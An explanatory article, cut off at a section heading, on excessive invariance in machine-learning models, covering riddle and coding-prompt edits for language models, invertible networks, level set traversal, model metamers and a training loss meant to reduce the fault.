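# Excessive invariance: AI models that ignore features humans consider decisive

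## What does it mean for a model to be too invariant?

A machine-learning model is excessively invariant when its input changes in a way that should change its output, but the output stays the same. Researchers have reported this fault in image classifiers, language models and models that take both pictures and text. In the opposite and better-known fault, a trivial change to the input, often one that no person would notice, changes the output.

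The answer to the riddle "Feed me I live, give me water I die. What am I?" is fire. If one word is changed so that water makes the thing thrive, fire no longer fits, but a plant does. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on thirty such pairs, each made of a popular riddle and a near-copy without the trick. Without extended reasoning, the models got 84.9% of the popular riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 99% to about 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few points. People, by contrast, did much better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). In roughly nine out of ten wrong answers to the altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there. The study did not count how often a model repeated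 the old answer word for word.

### When invariance helps and when it hurts

A classifier needs some invariance. It should recognize a cat in sunlight or lamplight, and on the left or right of the picture. Classification also requires invariance because a practically endless range of images has to share a short list of labels. Whether a model can safely ignore a difference depends on the task. A model that ignores lighting can still name animals, but it can't reliably tell day from night.

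Calling a model too invariant requires a source of right answers to compare it with. This source is called the oracle, and in practice it is usually a panel of people. An edit that changes the oracle's answer is a decisive change ("semantic perturbation" in the technical papers), and one that doesn't is a neutral change ("nuisance perturbation"). We can then sort every case by whether the right answer changed and whether the model's output changed.

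| | The output stays the same | The output changes |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer stays the same (neutral change) | Useful invariance: the photo gets darker and the label is still "cat" | Oversensitivity: a doubled space in a question flips the answer |
| The right answer changes (decisive change) | Excessive invariance: the task now asks for the minimum, and the model still writes the program for the maximum | A proper response, provided the new output is also correct |

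The doubled space is a real example from *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for reproducing the small slips that users make by accident. A doubled space, a typo or a swap of two easily confused words flipped an answer, even though a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, had rated both versions of the question as equivalent. These few examples don't show how often such flips happen.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) measured how often models miss edits such as swapping "maximum" and "minimum". It edited the wording of 50 programming practice problems step by step, gave the results to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each program against the tests for the *original* problem. A program that still passed had ignored the edit. When the edits reversed a pivotal word, only 54% of the programs stopped passing. This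 figure probably overstates how often the models followed the new instruction, since a program can also fail the old tests because it is broken, and the models failed to solve some 8–15% of the unedited problems. When the edits instead deleted words, up to 90% of the prompt, 85% of the programs still passed as long as the function kept its descriptive name. The models' tendency to produce a familiar solution helps them when text is missing, but it also makes them miss a reversed instruction.

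### The formal definition

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes an ordinary adversarial example roughly as an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a correct prediction becomes wrong. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adds the explicit condition that the altered input must keep its true label, which excludes changes to features that humans consider decisive. A developer who tests only for ordinary adversarial examples will therefore never find excessive invariance.

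Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, supplied the missing definition. Write o(x) for the oracle's answer to an input x, and G(x) for what the model computes from x. A different input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if

o(x) ≠ o(x*), while G(x) = G(x*).

Whenever the condition holds for the model's final answer, the model is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, because one output can't match two different right answers. A tester who knows that the right answers differ can detect this without knowing what either one is.

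The letter G is deliberately open, because "the same output" can mean several things. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, its activations. At the end of the chain come the logits: one raw score for each class, before any conversion into probabilities. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Two inputs may share only the predicted class, or all the logits, or already the activations of some inner layer. The set of all inputs that agree with x at a given level is the pre-image of x at that level, and these sets lie inside one another:

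same activations at a layer ⊆ same logits ⊆ same predicted class

(The paper as printed reverses the second sign.) The order holds because each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so two inputs that produce the same values at an inner layer also match at every later step. Inputs that match at a later step may still differ at an earlier one. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) and (9, 8, 2) differ, but both select the first of three classes.

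Networks routinely discard differences between inputs. A common component, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 produce the same output. Whether a difference can be recovered depends on where in the network it is lost. If two images share only a predicted class, their class scores may still differ, and a check on the model's confidence could detect this. If they share all the activations of an inner layer, no later layer can distinguish them, nor can any new classifier built on top of that layer.

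### One error, two descriptions

A model that sorts bananas from tomatoes could go by shape or colour. The oracle goes by shape. In the training pictures, all bananas were yellow and all tomatoes were red, and the model learned to go by colour, which let it classify every training picture correctly.

| Fruit | Shape | Colour | Oracle | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | long | yellow | banana | banana |
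| Red tomato | round | red | tomato | tomato |
| Red banana | long | red | banana | tomato |

A model that labels a red banana "tomato" makes a single mistake that can be described in two ways, depending on the starting image. Changing a yellow banana's colour to red leaves "banana" as the right answer, but the model's output switches to "tomato", so the model looks oversensitive to colour. Changing a red tomato's shape to a banana's makes "banana" the right answer, but the output stays "tomato", so the model looks excessively invariant to shape.

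Jacobsen and colleagues make this point in general form. If there is no limit on the size of the change, one wrongly classified input x* can satisfy both

D(x*) ≠ D(x₁) with o(x*) = o(x₁), and
D(x*) = D(x₂) with o(x*) ≠ o(x₂),

where D is the model's predicted class and x₁ and x₂ are two different starting points. *Get Global Guarantees* raises a related puzzle about ordinary adversarial examples: from the neighbour's point of view, the original input might just as well be the adversarial one.

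Oversensitivity and excessive invariance can describe the same error, but they are worth distinguishing, partly because they require different tests. Testing for oversensitivity requires edits that reliably preserve the right answer, while testing for excessive invariance requires edits that reliably change it. Faint noise on a photograph almost never changes the right answer, but convincingly turning one object into another takes work, often by hand. In text, answer-changing edits are easier to make. Swapping one name in a question for another usually changes the question's meaning, whereas reliable paraphrases are hard to produce automatically.

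The two faults also need different repairs. Suppose an engineer trains the fruit model to keep its answer when colour changes, and to keep labelling the training fruit correctly. If colour and shape are the only features, the model has to use shape, and both faults disappear. Real pictures have many more features, so the model might switch from colour to the background and still ignore shape. In the extreme case, a model that answers "banana" to everything has no oversensitivity, so it passes every test built from neutral changes.

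### Why the size of the change needs a limit

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the same fault more narrowly. It starts from an input x that the model classifies correctly. The model must assign the altered input x* the same class as x, the oracle must give x* a different label, and x* must lie within a fixed distance ε of x. The oracle can also label an image as belonging to no class. Such images don't count, so a digit scribbled over until nobody can read it is not an example of the fault.

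The limit excludes ordinary misclassifications. Without it, an "attack" on a handwritten 8 that the model recognises could consist of searching the collection for any unaltered digit that the model mistakes for an 8. That digit would satisfy the definition because the right answer differs and the output is the same, but the model's error rate already includes such mistakes. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit, but their definition also covers a match in the logits or in an inner layer, which is a far stricter requirement than a match in the predicted class.

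Under this limit, the change must be both small and decisive. Tramèr and colleagues turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly invariant models still classify it as a 3. The limit also resolves the ambiguity in the fruit example. If the red banana is close to the yellow banana and far from every tomato, the model can only be called oversensitive.

The limit ε on the size of a change doesn't measure how much the change affects an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each the same distance from the original. One version replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise across the picture. A model should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but no single value of ε separates them. They also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with the oracle is as hard as building a classifier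 that always does. Because a fixed distance can include changes that matter, training a model to keep its prediction the same within that distance can make it too invariant.

### Undersensitivity and overstability

Another name for excessive invariance, "overstability", comes from research on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. The term goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which contrasted image models, which treat two nearly identical pictures as different, with reading models, which treat two similar-looking sentences as the same although the meaning has changed. Their test, however, belongs in the oversensitivity cell of the table above, because they added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage and the models' answers changed when the right answer had not. A system that had correctly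 named John Elway as the quarterback in one Super Bowl switched to Jeff Dean, whom the new sentence placed in a made-up "Champ Bowl". Jia and Liang called the models overstable because they could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that shared its words. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which presents a Chinese test set, uses the word in this narrower sense.

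The term "undersensitivity" fits the definition more directly. Niu and Bansal studied over- and undersensitivity in dialogue models in 2018. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for altered questions to which a model gave the same answer as before, but with higher confidence. Asked which city in Victoria is "called the cricket ground of Australia", the language model BERT Large answered Melbourne with a probability of 63%. When "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" replaced "Australia" in the question, the model still answered Melbourne, with a probability of 75%.

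### Whose answer counts as right

All these definitions assume that the oracle o(x) gives each input a definite label, but human raters sometimes disagree. Tramèr and colleagues used 40 people and accepted a new label only if at least 70% of the raters agreed on it. The raters hardly ever disagreed about unaltered digits. But after an algorithm changed a small number of pixels in each of 100 digits, 55 got a new label under this rule, and the raters reached no consensus on some of the others. For those images, there is no fact about whether the change was decisive, at least at that threshold.

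The answer key can also turn out to be too narrow. One of the altered riddles has a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. The original has him leave on Sunday, and its solution is that Sunday is the name of the horse. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the literal answer to the altered version, that one night after Sunday is Monday. They then noticed that a horse called Sunday still works. Under the strict key, a model that repeats the old solution is excessively invariant. Under the more permissive key, which they used for their main results, it is right. (The models did worse on altered riddles under both.)

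*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports another example, found when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks. The re-grading exposed both broken evaluations and genuine model mistakes. In one of the genuine mistakes, all four attempts at an interference problem used the wavelength that the question had ruled out.

Language models can also disagree about whether an edit preserves a given property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two models to judge whether edits to a text were acceptable, and in particular whether they had kept the property under study. The models' agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the edits meant as harmless placebos, gpt-oss-120b accepted between 88% and 97%, while a stricter Qwen model accepted between 44% and 72%, often rejecting edits on the grounds that a synonym had made the text less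 fluent or changed the property.

Even within one paper, researchers can waver on which changes a model should ignore. Ismailov and Asanova call the deletion of words from a prompt harmless noise, which a model should ignore or ask about. But they also fault models for passing the tests after 90% of the prompt was deleted, because they think a model should fail in such cases.

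## How do we know that image classifiers ignore decisive content?

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which a typical classifier reduces to a thousand scores, so many different images are bound to share an output. Finding two such images is little evidence that the classifier ignores decisive content, unless people would put them in different classes.

We can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether such pairs exist. The fruit model, for example, sorted every training picture correctly by colour alone. Researchers have therefore constructed images by changing a picture while keeping a network's output, or its inner activations, fixed.

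### The same thousand scores for a different picture

An ordinary network discards information at layer after layer, so examining its last layer doesn't reveal what it has ignored. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues solved this problem by building a network that loses no information until it finally chooses a class. Every layer can be run backwards, so the final numbers determine the input exactly. An image made of d numbers produces d numbers as output. The first C, one for each class, are the logits, z_s. The other d − C, written z_n, are not used to classify the image. With a 224 × 224 photograph and 1,000 classes, 149,528 numbers would go unused.

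To find out what the unused numbers contain, they combined two images:

1. Run image A forwards and keep its logits, z_s(A).
2. Run image B forwards and keep its unused numbers, z_n(B).
3. Join the two sets and run the network F backwards, which gives a new image x* = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

Suppose the network turns a two-pixel image (a, b) into the logit z_s = a + b and a second value z_n = a − b. Image A = (3, 1) gives (4, 2), and image B = (0, 2) gives (2, −2). Combining z_s = 4 from A with z_n = −2 from B and solving for the pixels gives (1, 3), a new image with exactly the same logit as A.

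The new image looked like B. If the logits captured everything that identifies a digit, it would have shown A's digit, perhaps in B's handwriting. The same thing happened on both MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine practically any image content with any set of logits. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed exactly the same, so checking the model's confidence would not have revealed the change. Their evidence is published pictures rather than counts of raters' labels, but the pictures leave little doubt about which class they show.

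They also trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lies on, a task whose right answer can be calculated. The spheres had radii of 1 and 10 in a 100-dimensional space. After training on 500,000 points, the network classified every held-out point correctly. Yet by constructing new points with the same method, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on z_n, did not have this fault, which shows that the network had kept the information outside its logits.

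An obvious worry is that invertible networks are odd, and that the fault is theirs alone. In accuracy, at least, this one was unremarkable. It mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50, all standard classifiers of the time. More to the point, Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the attack on an ordinary network, ResNet152. It doesn't run backwards, so they took one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps until its logits came close to those of another image, by minimising

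(1/K) Σ (G(x)ₖ − G(x̃)ₖ)²,

where x supplies the logits to be matched, x̃ is the image under adjustment and K = 1,000 is the number of logits. The match is only approximate, but again images with entirely different content ended up with nearly the same scores.

Both versions have the same ambiguity as the red banana. The new image looks like B but gets A's label, so a sceptic could call it an ordinary adversarial example made from B and say that the experiment is only more evidence of oversensitivity.

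### From goose to terrier without losing confidence

One way to test whether a classifier ignores decisive content is to change one image gradually into another and check that the output stays the same throughout. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. A level set is the set of all images to which a model gives the same confidence for a certain class. The algorithm needs only the model's gradients, so it works on ordinary networks.

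The gradient g says how the model's loss (its error measured against the starting image's label) responds to each pixel. A small step along g raises the loss as fast as possible. A small step at right angles to g leaves it practically unchanged, and in an image made of d numbers there are d − 1 independent directions at right angles to g. In each round, the algorithm takes the difference between the target image x_t and the current image x, removes the part that lies along g, and moves a little way along what remains:

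Δx = x_t − x
c = (g · Δx) / ‖g‖²
x_new = x + η(Δx − c·g) − clip(εg, −ε, ε)

The last term is a small correction. A straight step drifts off the level set because the set curves, so the algorithm also changes each pixel by at most ε in the direction that lowers the loss. On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01 and ε = 0.002, ran 400 rounds, and required the confidence to stay within 0.2 of its starting value.

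In two dimensions, let x = (1, 1), x_t = (5, 3) and g = (1, −1). Then Δx = (4, 2), g · Δx = 2 and ‖g‖² = 2, so c = 2/2 = 1. Subtracting c·g from Δx leaves (3, 3), which is perpendicular to g. With η = 0.1, the step is (0.3, 0.3). With ε = 0.01, the correction subtracts (0.01, −0.01), and x moves to (1.29, 1.31). The distance to the target drops from 4.47 to 4.08.

If the gradient were the same everywhere, the steps (ignoring the correction) would end at (4, 4), the point nearest the target on the line of equal loss. The search can't remove the part of the difference from the target that lies along g. That is one direction out of two in this example but one out of 150,528 in a photograph, which largely explains why the search can get so close to its target.

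In the paper's main illustration, the walk starts at a photograph of a goose and moves toward one of a Scottish terrier. The final picture is plainly a dog, but an ordinary ResNet-50 labels every image, including the last, "goose" with very high confidence. The same happened for every pairing of five images, one each of a goose, a terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that confidence stays high along the straight line from the goose to the finished "dog", even though the algorithm's own path may bend. They call such a region of high confidence star-like, meaning that straight lines from a central point reach the other points without leaving the region. A line of high confidence seems to run from each photograph towards almost any image of any other class, but confidence collapses if the line continues even slightly beyond the finished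 image. They tested only lines to images their own algorithm had produced, so they haven't mapped the whole region.

Ordinary adversarial examples behaved differently. For 1,000 pairs of images, the researchers altered one image so that ResNet-50 gave it the other's class, then followed the straight line between the two. Confidence in that class was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. The walk therefore shows something that an ordinary adversarial example doesn't, which is that the "dog" belongs to one connected region around the goose. But it doesn't resolve the ambiguity at the far end, where the image differs only slightly from a real photograph of a terrier.

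They then tested four models on about 1,000 photographs, with five targets each. The models were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches across the whole image. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The table gives the distance to the target in LPIPS, a measure that is computed from another network and tracks human judgements of similarity, where 0 means no difference. The triangle is the set of all blends of the starting photograph and two finished images.

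| Model | Confidence in the starting photograph | Distance from finished image to target | Average confidence on the straight line | Average confidence in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.219 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

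On the two adversarially trained models, the search stopped further from its target, and the finished images sometimes contained visible traces of the starting photograph. By that measure, adversarial training helped. But the robust ResNet-50 stayed confident over a much larger part of the triangle than the ordinary one did, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this kind of blindness worse. (Tramèr and colleagues had found something similar on handwritten digits.)

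The comparison is a little unfair, because a search that stops further from its target gets a higher triangle score. A separate trial stopped the search on the ordinary ResNet-50 after 200 rounds. The finished images were slightly further from their targets, on average, than the robust model's, but the triangle score rose only to 0.70. So most of the gap for ResNet-50 is probably real. The evidence for DeiT-S is less clear, because the robust version is less confident to begin with.

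### Images grown from noise

Both of these methods steer towards a picture from another class, so they find the kind of blindness the researcher was looking for. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead start with white noise and adjust it until it produces the same activations as a real photograph at one chosen stage of a network. The procedure doesn't reward the result for looking like the photograph or for looking different from it. The result is called a model metamer, after the metamers of human vision, such as two mixtures of different wavelengths of light that look like the same colour.

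Over 24,000 steps, the adjustment minimises ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the photograph's activations and A′ is the metamer's. The match is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues used a metamer only if it met two conditions. Its activations had to be more similar to the photograph's, on three separate measures, than activations were within a million randomly chosen pairs of images. The model also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label.

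They then showed people each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and asked them to pick one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or clock. If a network ignores only what people also ignore when they name an object, people should still recognise the metamer. In-lab participants got about 89% of natural photographs right in an earlier run of this task, and the online participants did at least as well.

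Participants recognised metamers from early stages well, which isn't surprising because those images still closely resemble the photograph. Recognition fell stage by stage for metamers from all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets, and was close to the guessing rate of one in sixteen by the end. Many of the late metamers look like coloured static. Participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not suggest a particular wrong object.

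Feather and colleagues also tested two speech-recognition networks. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, which was one of 793 possible words. Again, participants' recognition dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sound like noise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) later applied the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

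Labelling a picture of static "dog" is a different sort of failure from labelling a terrier "goose", because people would assign the static to no class at all. Under the narrower definition by Tramèr and colleagues, such images don't count as invariance-based adversarial examples. The match is still demanding, because it covers all the activations at an inner stage. Failing the test is evidence of excessive invariance, but passing it doesn't show that a network can recognise anything, since a network that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly.

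### Quirks of individual networks

Feather and colleagues ruled out a few possible explanations for the static. One was that training on labels teaches a network to discard everything but the label. Four networks trained without labels, by learning to match different crops of the same picture, had late metamers that were about as unrecognisable. Another was that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training on images with scrambled textures, which is known to weaken that reliance, made no difference.

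Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision model tested easier for people to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers less accurately than natural photographs, even though they only had to choose among 16 categories, which is often possible with badly distorted pictures. For the speech networks, applying the adversarial changes to an inner stage modelled on the ear worked better than applying them to the sound wave.

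Robustness to small changes and human-like invariance appear to be different things. Among 25 adversarially trained vision models, resistance to attacks did not significantly predict how recognisable a model's metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One filtered the image before shrinking it, so that fine patterns didn't turn into false coarse ones, and the other began with a stage modelled on the brain's visual cortex. The two were equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at its middle stages. Robustness and human-like invariance can differ because robustness only requires a model to give the label "dog" to everything that looks just like a given dog. A model can do this and still give the same label to things that don't look like dogs.

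The most informative test used other networks in place of people. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the others and found that metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50 were generally unrecognisable to other networks, as they were to people. Across 219 stages of various vision models, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and the task can't require ignoring it, since other networks do the same task without doing so.

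Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share, but nobody can check this directly, because making metamers requires full access to a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are avoidable in models, since simple changes to training and design removed a good part of them.

If the quirks belong to single networks, an image that has to match several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the noise. Late-stage metamers from a single VGG19 or a single vision transformer were unrecognisable, as before, but those from a group of four convolutional networks (the older design, which applies the same small filters all over the image) remained recognisable.

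Vision transformers didn't follow the pattern. A group of four ordinary ones still produced unrecognisable metamers, and a group of four adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to classify. This suggests that transformers ignore some of the same content. However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks and a set of image-quality scores, not with human participants. Other networks have been good stand-ins for people in this kind of test, but a human study would be especially useful for images that look natural and that those networks still fail to classify.

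### Where in the network the mismatch lies

On Feather and colleagues' evidence, the mismatch with human vision is worst at the late stages. Two newer experiments complicate this.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one stage of a network while still strongly activating one output unit, such as the one for "cup". Metamers, by contrast, stay fairly close to the original at the matched stage. The search evolves candidate images by trial and selection, without gradients. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it at a middle stage changed textures, and maximizing it at a late stage changed the object's pose or the number of objects.

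Twenty-five people saw each of the resulting images for 50 milliseconds and chose from 12 categories. Images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 were easier to recognise overall than images from an ordinary one, in line with the earlier work. But the robust network's images became harder to recognise the deeper the stage at which the search had stretched them, while the ordinary network's late-stage images were its easiest. So the advantage of adversarial training shrinks for more abstract kinds of change. It may also depend on the type of training, because when the adversarial changes were capped per pixel instead of in total, the images stayed recognisable to other networks at every depth.

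Tausani and colleagues hold only one unit's activation steady, and only roughly. An image can keep its "cup" score while another class scores higher, so their images may not meet the strict definition of excessive invariance.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reversed the procedure and measured human metamers directly. Their system alters a photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50 and adjusts the size of the change according to whether the participant can still see a difference. Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's first-layer features than to changes in its late features. The researchers infer that human vision and the network are less aligned at the early stages, which seems to contradict Feather's result.

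I think the two results are compatible because they concern different failures. In the 2026 experiment, the network detects a change that people miss, which is closer to oversensitivity, while in the 2023 experiment it fails to detect an enormous change that people see. The tasks also differ, since spotting any difference at all is much harder than naming the object.

Some evidence also exists for encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a scene from detailed features at some points and blurred features elsewhere. Its developers tried CLIP, an encoder that learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The rebuilt scenes were better and closer to the originals with DINOv2. With CLIP, a sharper input picture did not significantly improve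 image quality. The developers conclude that CLIP's features for individual patches hold similar information for sharp and blurred pictures, mainly the general type of scene. However, the system may have failed to extract detail that was there, since they retrained it for CLIP for only 100,000 steps. Whether lost sharpness is decisive also depends on the task, since it matters for reading a label but hardly for telling a beach from a kitchen.

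### Does this matter for ordinary pictures?

Feather and colleagues grant that networks trained to recognise objects or speech often agree with people on natural images and sounds, but disagree with them on stimuli derived from the network itself. Late-stage metamers are stimuli of this kind, and no camera would ever produce one. Modern networks have so many adjustable parameters that many different functions fit the training data, and it would be surprising if all of those functions agreed with human vision on images that look like static.

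When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the invertible network's unused numbers, it mislabelled 0.34% of MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original classifier, which used the logits. Both halves of the output therefore identify the class of ordinary digits, so a classifier can ignore either half and still be accurate. The hybrid images pair the logits of one digit with the unused numbers of another, a combination that practically never occurs in real digits.

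One classifier for the two spheres calculates a point's distance from the centre using every coordinate except the last. It can still reach perfect accuracy on random points, because one coordinate out of many contributes very little to the distance. But changing only that coordinate can move a point to the other sphere without changing the classifier's output.

Level Set Traversal produces images much closer to real photographs. On the ordinary ResNet-50, they differed from the photographs by about 0.008 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But reaching them takes hundreds of guided steps, and after ten steps the picture is still visibly different from the target. Random camera noise is very unlikely to produce the right pattern, so the method is more relevant to deliberate attempts to fool a model than to everyday errors.

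The search by Tausani and colleagues partly answers the objection, because all its images come from a generator trained on naturalistic pictures and so don't look like static. People still had trouble recognizing many of them. However, the images are still synthetic, and the networks tested were small by current standards.

The most direct evidence on practical consequences suggests that metamers may be a poor warning sign. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision models on two benchmarks of unusual but recognisable pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes and filtered photographs. Models with more recognisable metamers did no better on either benchmark (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant). With so few models, the comparison could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

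An image classifier that ignores decisive content makes errors when the clue it relies on no longer matches the rest of the image. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with digits that any person could read. They added a single pixel to each training image, with its position indicating the class, and left it out of the test images. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training but mislabelled 73.8% of the test digits. In a second version, each class had its own background texture during training, and the textures were shuffled in the test images. The error rate rose to 87.8%. Real photographs seldom contain a clue as reliable as a planted pixel, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. But they do show that the network had learned to classify the training digits without relying on their shapes.

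## Why does ordinary training leave decisive features unused?

The network that sorted digits by a planted pixel had met its training objective almost perfectly. Ordinary training lowers a classifier's cross-entropy loss. For each example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the right label. If the pixel alone brings p close to 1, the loss is near zero, so learning the digit's shape as well would barely lower it.

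### No credit for a second clue

In information theory, the mutual information I(y;z) is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely labels. The conditional mutual information I(y;z|w) is the amount by which learning z reduces uncertainty about y for someone who already knows w.

Jacobsen and colleagues applied these terms to the logits z_s and the unused numbers z_n of their invertible network. Since that network loses nothing, the two together hold everything the image x reveals about the label:

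I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)

Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the logits and the label. Once the logits determine the label, the network's remaining outputs, z_n, add no further information about it, however informative they are on their own.

Take the fruit model again, with equal numbers of bananas and tomatoes, so the label holds one bit. Suppose the logits contain only the colour and z_n contains only the shape.

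| Bits of information about the fruit | Colour alone | Shape, for someone who knows the colour | Shape alone | Colour, for someone who knows the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pictures with random colours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In training, colour alone provides the one bit needed to choose the label, so shape adds no information. When colours are random, the picture still contains that bit, but only in the shape, which the classifier ignores.

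### A loss that penalises leftover clues

The same total also splits the other way:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n)

This suggests a remedy, which is to drive I(y;z_n) to zero. Jacobsen and colleagues do so with what they call the independence cross-entropy loss:

min over θ, max over φ: −Σ yᵢ log F(x)ᵢ + Σ yᵢ log D(z_n)ᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and F(x)ᵢ is the probability that the main network computes from its logits. D is a "nuisance classifier", a second network that tries to read the label from z_n. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. Adjusting D's parameters φ raises the second term by making D better at its task, while adjusting the main network's parameters θ lowers it by making z_n less useful to D. An invertible network can't delete a clue, so it has to rearrange its output until z_n no longer gives the label away. (In practice, they also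 add a term that pushes each number in z_n towards a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and width are learned too. This makes training more stable.)

Their theorem says when this protects a classifier against shifted data, such as digits without the planted pixel. It supposes that training has succeeded completely, so that I(y;z_n) = 0 on the training data, and it makes two assumptions about the shifted data:

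1. The shift doesn't make z_n more informative about the label: I_shift(y;z_n) ≤ I_train(y;z_n).
2. Knowing z_n doesn't make the logits more informative: I_shift(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I_shift(y;z_s).

By the first assumption, I_shift(y;z_n) is zero, so I_shift(y;x) equals I_shift(y;z_s|z_n). By the second, that is at most I_shift(y;z_s). But the network computes the logits from x, so they can't hold more information than x does. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the logits contain everything that the shifted image still reveals about its label. (The theorem as printed equates the logits' information with that of the training images, but the proof in the appendix gives the version here.)

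Without the second assumption, the fruit network could satisfy the new loss and still classify by colour alone. It could keep colour in the logits and record in z_n only whether shape and colour match. In training they always match, so z_n carries no information about the fruit. With random colours, identifying the fruit requires both the colour and the match, but the classifier still uses only the colour. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the trained network arranges its information, which nobody can tell from the shifted images. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the highest logit belongs to the right class.

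Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on shiftMNIST, their name for the digits with planted clues. These are the error rates on test digits after they removed the pixel or shuffled the backgrounds:

| Network and loss | One-pixel code | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

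On the same network, the new loss cut the error rate by 22.36 percentage points for the pixel and 13.72 for the backgrounds. The paper's headline gains of about 38 and 28 points are larger because they also include the switch from the ResNet to the invertible network. For the backgrounds, that switch alone cut the error rate by 14.12 points, about as much as the new loss did.

So the loss helps, which supports the explanation, but it leaves most of the textured digits misclassified. One likely reason is that training removes only some of the information about the digit's identity from z_n. On plain digits, a classifier trained on z_n alone had an error rate of 27.70% under the new loss, compared with 0.34% under ordinary cross-entropy and about 90% for random guessing. Even so, in hybrid images made with the new network, changing z_n altered the digit's style but no longer its identity.

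### How one feature starves another

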